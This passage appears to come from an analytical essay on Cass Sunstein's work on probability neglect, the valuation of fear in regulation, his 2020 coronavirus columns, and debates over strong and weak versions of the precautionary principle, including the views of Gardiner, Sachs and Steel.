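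Giving people accurate information is often the cheapest way to reduce fear, so it makes sense to try that first. But Sunstein wrote in 2002 that a government is unlikely to succeed by simply emphasizing that the probability is low. He cited an experiment by Kip Viscusi in which people received conflicting information about a risk from industry and government. They gave more weight to the more alarming account, whichever side it came from. The research on nuclear waste and radon was more encouraging about comparisons with normal levels, provided they came from a trusted, neutral source.

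Sunstein also suggested changing the subject and letting time pass. He noted that after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush encouraged Americans to fly by presenting flying as patriotic, without emphasizing the low probability of another attack.

If none of this works, a government may have to consider more expensive measures, and whether they are justified can depend on how much it values relief from fear. In the sniper case, valuing each death prevented at $10 million makes preventing ten worth $100 million, or $20 for each of 5 million residents. If each resident would pay another $20 to stop being afraid, the total benefit of stopping the snipers doubles. If the danger had been 100 times smaller but equally frightening, preventing the deaths would be worth only 20 cents per resident, while relief from fear would still be worth $20, or 99% of the total benefit.

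### Do the checks still work?

Sunstein wants institutions that are partly protected from short-term public alarm. He supports a general requirement to weigh costs against benefits, and review of agencies' proposed rules by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. Courts can also help. In a 1980 case about workplace chemicals, the Supreme Court required the federal workplace safety agency to show that a risk was "significant" before regulating it. The Court suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer would not qualify, but that a one-in-a-thousand chance might.

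In 1991, a federal appeals court struck down much of the Environmental Protection Agency's ban on asbestos products. The agency had estimated that banning asbestos shingles would cost $23 million to $34 million and save 0.32 lives, or $72 million to $106 million per life saved. Sunstein sees cost-benefit analysis as a safeguard against probability neglect because an agency has to estimate the probability of harm to produce such figures.

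Counting fear as a cost weakens this safeguard. If people's fear barely responds to probability, the amount they would pay to be rid of it will barely respond either. An agency that adds this amount to a rule's benefits can justify regulating an almost nonexistent danger if it is frightening enough, which is the kind of rule the review was supposed to filter out. Counting fear would also reward groups that frighten the public, and Sunstein himself says that interest groups exploit people's emotions by stressing the worst case.

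Sunstein still differs from the populist, who treats public fear as a reason to regulate the danger, because he treats fear as a harm to be reduced at the lowest cost. An expensive rule that doesn't calm anyone gets no credit for reducing fear, and a cheap, visible measure or a good information campaign may be better. He also insists that agencies assess the probability of harm even when fear might decide whether a rule is justified. Agencies could go further and list the value of lives saved separately from the value of reduced fear, to show how much of the case for a rule depends on each.

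Protecting officials from public pressure may not be enough, because they have their own reasons to overreact. An article in *Slate* argues that public safety officials rarely explain how unlikely terrorism is, and that they use a form of probability neglect to justify questionable spending. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe a related "action bias," in which officials do too much because they get credit for acting.

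### The coronavirus columns

Sunstein applied the idea of probability neglect to the coronavirus in an early 2020 column for Bloomberg Opinion. He wrote that nobody could yet specify the size of the threat, but that many people were "more scared than they have any reason to be," and that probability neglect was the best explanation. He thought most people in North America and Europe did not need to worry much about catching the disease at that point. He predicted that unless the disease was contained soon, it would cause far more fear and economic disruption than the actual risk warranted.

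He also recommended telling people directly how low their risk was, which he said would likely calm them. In 2002, he had considered a similar approach unlikely to work.

By March 26, 2020, Sunstein supported strict measures. In his Bloomberg Opinion column *This Time the Numbers Show We Can't Be Too Careful*, he argued that the best available estimates justified extensive precautions despite their economic cost. He relied on an analysis by Michael Greenstone and Vishan Nigam, who estimated that moderate social distancing would prevent 1.7 million American deaths over seven months. Valued at $10 million per death prevented, the benefit was $17 trillion. Adjusting for the age of the people saved reduced it to just over $8 trillion, or about $60,000 per household. Linda Thunstrom and colleagues estimated that the benefits of stricter distancing would exceed its costs by about $5 trillion, although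 a very slow economic recovery could eliminate that gain.

The two columns do not strictly contradict each other. The earlier one was mainly about a person's risk at that moment, when few people in most Western cities had the disease, while the later one was about what would happen to the whole country over several months. Sunstein had also warned that the situation was "very fluid," and he changed his advice when estimates became available, as a supporter of cost-benefit analysis should.

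Still, Sunstein's original diagnosis was premature. A writer in UnHerd asked how he could call people's sense of risk exaggerated if nobody knew how large the threat was. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer similarly argued in *Why what does not kill us makes us panic* that the outbreak's risks could not be calculated with confidence, and that people would learn only in hindsight whether they had overreacted or underreacted.

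With an infectious disease, today's risk is also a poor guide to how much precaution is sensible, because each case can lead to more. The 1.7 million deaths in Greenstone and Nigam's estimate equal about 1 in 200 Americans. A person who canceled a trip in February 2020 may have ignored the odds or correctly guessed that they were about to get much worse. Sunstein offered no evidence of how likely frightened people thought they were to be harmed. His main evidence was the electric-shock experiment, in which researchers told every participant the exact probability of a shock.

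## Does the precautionary principle give any guidance?

People often invoke the precautionary principle, popularly summarized as "better safe than sorry," when the size of a danger is unknown, as it was early in the coronavirus outbreak. Sunstein's main objection is that the principle's strong form gives no guidance, because it rules out every option, including doing nothing.

### Weak and strong versions

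In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein arranges the many definitions of the principle on a continuum from weak to strong. Weak versions merely allow governments to act before the evidence of harm is conclusive. The best-known example is the Rio Declaration, which 172 countries adopted in 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

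Sunstein accepts this version and considers it close to a truism, since people wear seat belts without being certain they will crash. He still finds it useful because some people demand certainty before acting, and well-organized private groups can exploit that demand. In a poll from the late 1990s, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps against global warming until it was sure there was a problem.

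Strong versions of the principle make precaution the default. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued after a 1998 meeting in Wisconsin, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also places the burden of proof on those who propose the activity. The declaration of a European conference called Seas at Risk goes further. It says that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about an activity's safety is sufficient to stop it.

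The legal scholar Richard Stewart classifies versions of the precautionary principle by what they require of governments. Under the mildest, uncertainty does not rule out regulation. Others require a margin of safety or the best available technology, and the strictest prohibits an activity unless its supporters can show that it poses no appreciable risk.

Sunstein argues against a strong version of the precautionary principle, which calls for regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment. The risk must have some scientific plausibility, but he sets this threshold very low.

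### The paralysis argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The strong principle forbids any step that creates a possible risk of serious harm.
2. Every option, including doing nothing, creates such a risk.
3. The strong principle therefore forbids every option.

The strong principle forbids growing genetically modified crops because they might damage ecosystems or people's health. But the crops might also make food cheaper and more nutritious. Sunstein gives the example of "golden rice," which could have large benefits in developing countries. If people would go hungry or fall ill without such crops, banning them also creates a possible risk of serious harm, so the strong principle forbids the ban too.

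A nuclear reactor accident could be catastrophic, but a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and contributes to global warming. Sunstein acknowledges that a country could turn to solar power instead, but says that such alternatives have problems of feasibility and expense. That reply is weaker now that solar power is much cheaper than it was in 2003. But the principle's threshold is so low that some possible harm from mining or land use might be enough to forbid solar power as well.

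The cost of a regulation can also create a risk, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates that society loses one life for every $7.25 million or $15 million it spends on regulation. A stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year. At those rates, that spending would cause about 13 to 28 deaths a year, while estimates of the lives the limit would save each year ranged from 5 to 112.

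Researchers dispute the link between regulatory spending and deaths, and Sunstein does not endorse any particular figure. But the strong principle requires only a plausible possibility of harm, so the possibility of these deaths would be enough to forbid the stricter limit. Someone comparing the numbers would instead try to find out whether the limit was likely to save closer to 5 lives or 112.

The strong principle can't be used to make that comparison because probability matters only for crossing the threshold. Any two dangers that cross it call for the same response, even if one is a thousand times as likely as the other, so the principle in effect requires probability neglect.

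### Why the principle seems useful

Sunstein argues that many people think the strong principle tells them what to do, even though it forbids everything, because they notice only some of the risks. Governments are selective too. In *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change* (2005), he argues that Europeans take more precautions against climate change and genetically modified food, while Americans have been highly cautious about terrorism and abandoned hazardous waste, so Europe is not more cautious than the United States in general.

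Sunstein names five mechanisms that hide some of the risks. One is loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes an equal gain. People who compare a new technology with the status quo notice the harm it might do but pay less attention to the benefits they would miss without it. This would explain why the possible harms of genetically modified food seem more important than the lives it might save.

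A belief that nature is benevolent has a similar effect. Most of the public thinks that natural chemicals are safer than man-made ones, but 85% of toxicologists surveyed disagreed that they are generally less harmful. Sunstein also cites an estimate that radiation causes 1,265 cancer deaths in England each year, only 25 of them from human sources.

The availability heuristic makes some dangers easier to recall than others. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, gave Americans a vivid example of what could go wrong. France relies heavily on nuclear power but had no comparable accident to remember, which Sunstein thinks partly explains why it had no strong movement against reactors. It takes more thought to see that restricting nuclear power could lead to deaths from coal.

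Probability neglect makes people feel they must act against a remote danger. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein gives the example of the Washington sniper attacks, when some people took precautions that involved extra driving. He thinks some of these precautions very likely increased people's overall risk.

Sunstein calls the last mechanism "system neglect," a failure to see that changing one part of a system affects the others. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner tested this with computer simulations in which people tried to improve life in a poor region. Many participants, including highly educated ones, caused disasters. They might add cattle, for example, without anticipating that the larger herds would overgraze the land.

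Sunstein gives the example of New York City parents who demanded that schools remove asbestos. A child's risk of cancer from the asbestos was about a third of the risk of being struck by lightning. When the removal closed schools for weeks, the parents turned against it. Similarly, 59% of Americans in the late 1990s supported the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, but 52% said they would oppose it if it cost the average household $50 a month. These reversals suggest that people had not thought about the drawbacks, although some may have expected them to be small.

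Sunstein ranks system neglect above probability neglect among the five mechanisms. He writes that people who use the precautionary principle "most often" fall victim to system neglect, and that probability neglect "plays a role as well." This ranking is a judgment, since he does not measure how much each mechanism contributes.

Probability neglect alone couldn't make the precautionary principle seem to give guidance. Someone who ignored probability for every danger would be as alarmed by coal as by nuclear power, and couldn't choose between them. Loss aversion and availability do more to explain why people overlook one of the two dangers. Sunstein suggests that loss aversion and probability neglect often work together, because potential losses arouse intense emotions and potential gains do not. People may therefore ignore how unlikely a new technology is to hurt them while feeling little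 about the harm it could prevent.

System neglect deserves its high ranking only in a limited sense. Saying that people neglect the side effects of a precaution nearly repeats the claim that they notice only some of the risks. It does not explain why they notice, for example, the dangers of pesticides but not the dangers of doing without them.

### Maximin and the Anti-Catastrophe Principle

One way to avoid paralysis is to use the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Unlike the strong precautionary principle, maximin can rank options that all carry some risk, but it ignores probability by design.

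Suppose someone must either lose $900 for certain or face a 1/1,000 chance of losing $1,000. The expected loss from taking the chance is only $1. But a person who follows maximin compares only the worst outcomes, so they would accept the certain loss of $900 over a possible loss of $1,000, even if the chance were one in a billion.

Ordinary caution is much milder than maximin. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1,980, which has an expected loss of $19.80. They give up 20 cents for security, while a person who follows maximin gives up $899 by accepting a certain loss of $900 to avoid a 1/1,000 chance of losing $1,000. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) discusses intermediate views that give worst cases extra weight without considering them alone. But to justify accepting the $900 loss, a person would have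 to give the 1/1,000 chance a weight of about 0.9.

Sunstein is more sympathetic to maximin under uncertainty. Without probabilities, officials can't compare expected values, so maximin can't be faulted for ignoring probability. Even so, he had three reservations in 2003. He thought people who mean maximin when they invoke the precautionary principle should say so and defend it directly. Using maximin could also divert money to the least understood dangers, since officials would assume the worst only about those. And research often supplies the missing probabilities, so gathering information may be better than acting immediately on the worst case.

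A lack of probabilities does not by itself lead to maximin, either. Some advocates of precaution prefer minimax regret, a rule that minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best result a person could have had. In the example above, accepting the certain loss could leave someone $900 worse off than taking the chance, while taking the chance could leave them only $100 worse off than accepting the loss. Minimax regret therefore favors taking the chance, while maximin favors the certain loss, although neither rule uses probabilities.

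In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein relies mainly on cost-benefit analysis but adds an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for dangers that are uncertain and potentially catastrophic. Under this principle, governments should identify the worst cases and try to prevent them, provided that the costs "are not huge" and the effort does not take resources from more pressing problems. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, objects that with these conditions the principle would rarely apply. Sunstein's main example is global warming, and reducing a danger on that scale will almost always be expensive.

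Sunstein developed this position further in three later books. *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) sets out separate principles for catastrophic and irreversible harms. If a harm is irreversible, it can be worth paying to keep options open while learning more. *Au-delà du principe de précaution* (2010) proposes a principle of "prudent precaution", which would balance costs and benefits, including the risks that precautions create, and give special attention to irreversible and potentially catastrophic harms. *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), which discusses COVID-19 and climate change, defends maximin for a limited set of cases where the probabilities are unknown and the worst outcome is catastrophic.

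These principles still require some judgment about likelihood, because people can imagine a catastrophe that might follow from almost any policy. Jeroen Hopster writes that scholars on both sides of the debate agree that precaution is warranted only if the harm is a realistic possibility. Officials need some evidence to make that judgment, though they may not need a numerical probability.

### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

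The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), also restricts maximin to certain cases. As Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), summarizes the proposal, governments should take a precaution when four conditions hold:

- Nothing is known about the probabilities of the outcomes.
- The precaution is certain to prevent a catastrophe.
- The precaution costs very little.
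- Every alternative might lead to a catastrophe.

The paralysis argument fails against this version. The principle does not apply if the precaution itself might cause a catastrophe, because its conditions are then not met. When they are met, it recommends only the precaution.

The drawback is that the principle covers only easy cases. Steel points out that many different decision rules would give the same answer when a cheap measure is sure to prevent a catastrophe. This core case therefore does little to show what to do when the precaution is expensive or might not work. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, casts doubt on whether any single rule can capture what people mean by precaution.

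Sunstein makes a similar complaint in *Laws of Fear*, saying that real environmental problems usually involve hard trade-offs. But this also counts against his own Anti-Catastrophe Principle, since he applies it only when the costs are not huge. In harder cases, he and Gardiner both need another way to decide how much a precaution is worth.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Sachs defends a strong version of the precautionary principle that covers much more than catastrophes. In this version, the government presumes that regulation should apply when a product or activity poses a serious threat, even if the science is uncertain. A company can overcome this presumption by showing that the risk from its product or activity is acceptable.

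American drug regulation already works this way. A company may not sell a new drug until it has tested the drug and shown the Food and Drug Administration that it is safe and effective. Pesticide makers must likewise show that their products will not have "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment." Neither system demands proof of zero risk, and companies have still brought new products to market under both. Sachs also notes that the default could be a warning label or a limit on how people use the product instead of a ban, and that lawmakers could let a company overcome the default by showing that the benefits exceed the costs.

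Sachs accuses Sunstein of attacking a "caricature" of the principle. Sunstein's definition covers every "possible" risk, however speculative the evidence, while Sachs limits the principle to serious threats. Sunstein says in *Laws of Fear* that the strongest version may be a position nobody is ultimately willing to hold. The charge is partly fair, because Sunstein's target resembles the Seas at Risk declaration more than drug regulation. But the Wingspread Statement isn't limited to serious threats either, and Sachs had to add that condition himself.

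Sunstein replies that strict drug testing has victims too, because patients can die while waiting for a medicine that would have saved them. He asks whether it is more precautionary to require extensive testing or to do the opposite. In practice, the burden of proof settles this because it falls on the company. An official can delay a drug without first proving that the delay is safe.

That makes the rule workable, but it does not show that the rule prevents more deaths than it causes. The best argument for placing the burden on companies is that they profit from their products and are in a good position to test them. If they can sell a product until someone proves it dangerous, they have little reason to look for problems. How much testing to require is a separate question, which depends on weighing the harm from bad drugs against the harm from delay. Sachs accepts that lawmakers should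 consider such trade-offs and that his principle should not govern every risk.

### Steel's consistency test

Steel takes the charge of incoherence more seriously than many defenders of precaution do. Some of those defenders suggest ignoring a danger unless the evidence for it reaches a fixed threshold. Steel replies that the contradiction returns whenever the evidence that the precaution itself would cause harm reaches the same threshold.

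Others argue that it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. But Steel points out that a regulation is itself something the government does, so this argument counts against regulations with harmful side effects. It therefore may not answer the example of genetically modified crops, even though a ban might seem only to withhold a benefit.

Steel's own solution treats the principle as a template with three adjustable parts: how strong the evidence must be, how serious the harm must be, and what precaution to take. Filling in the parts produces a particular version of the principle. Steel then requires the precaution to be proportional to the threat, which he defines through two tests. Consistency requires that the version used to justify a precaution not also recommend against that precaution. Efficiency requires people to choose the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency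 test.

Suppose one version of the precautionary principle is to ban any energy source that might cause a catastrophe. It recommends banning nuclear power, but if the country would burn more coal as a result, it also recommends against the ban, because global warming might be catastrophic too. This version fails the consistency test, so it can't justify the ban. Another version might be to replace any energy source that causes widespread harm in normal operation if a feasible alternative doesn't. It could recommend replacing coal with nuclear power without also recommending against the change.

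Consistency does not always single out one policy, because a version of the principle that required stronger evidence of harm might also pass the consistency test and recommend a different policy. People could therefore still choose the version that supports what they already want. Efficiency narrows the choice, but only among precautions that have already passed that test. Steel adds that nobody should require so much evidence that scientific uncertainty becomes a reason for endless delay.

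The French constitution calls for "proportionate" measures against serious environmental harm even when science cannot establish the risk. Sunstein asked how a measure can be proportionate to a risk whose size nobody knows. Steel's consistency test gives a partial answer, because people can apply it without exact probabilities, but they still have to judge how plausible each harm is.

### What the paralysis argument defeats

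The paralysis argument is sound against a principle forbidding every step that might cause serious harm, but not against the versions that Gardiner, Sachs and Steel defend, because none of them forbids every such step. Sunstein anticipated this kind of reply in 2003, when he wrote that people could amend the principle to avoid paralysis, but that it would then become "much less distinctive" and increasingly resemble a weighing of costs and benefits.

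He is right that the amended versions require more weighing than a slogan like "better safe than sorry" suggests. But they can still lead to different decisions from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, particularly when the data for it don't exist. When Sachs wrote in 2011, the government had to show that an industrial chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it, and most chemicals lacked even basic data on toxicity. A chemical that nobody had studied could therefore stay on the market. Under Sachs's version, the manufacturer of a potentially hazardous chemical would have to produce the missing data and show that people could use the chemical safely.
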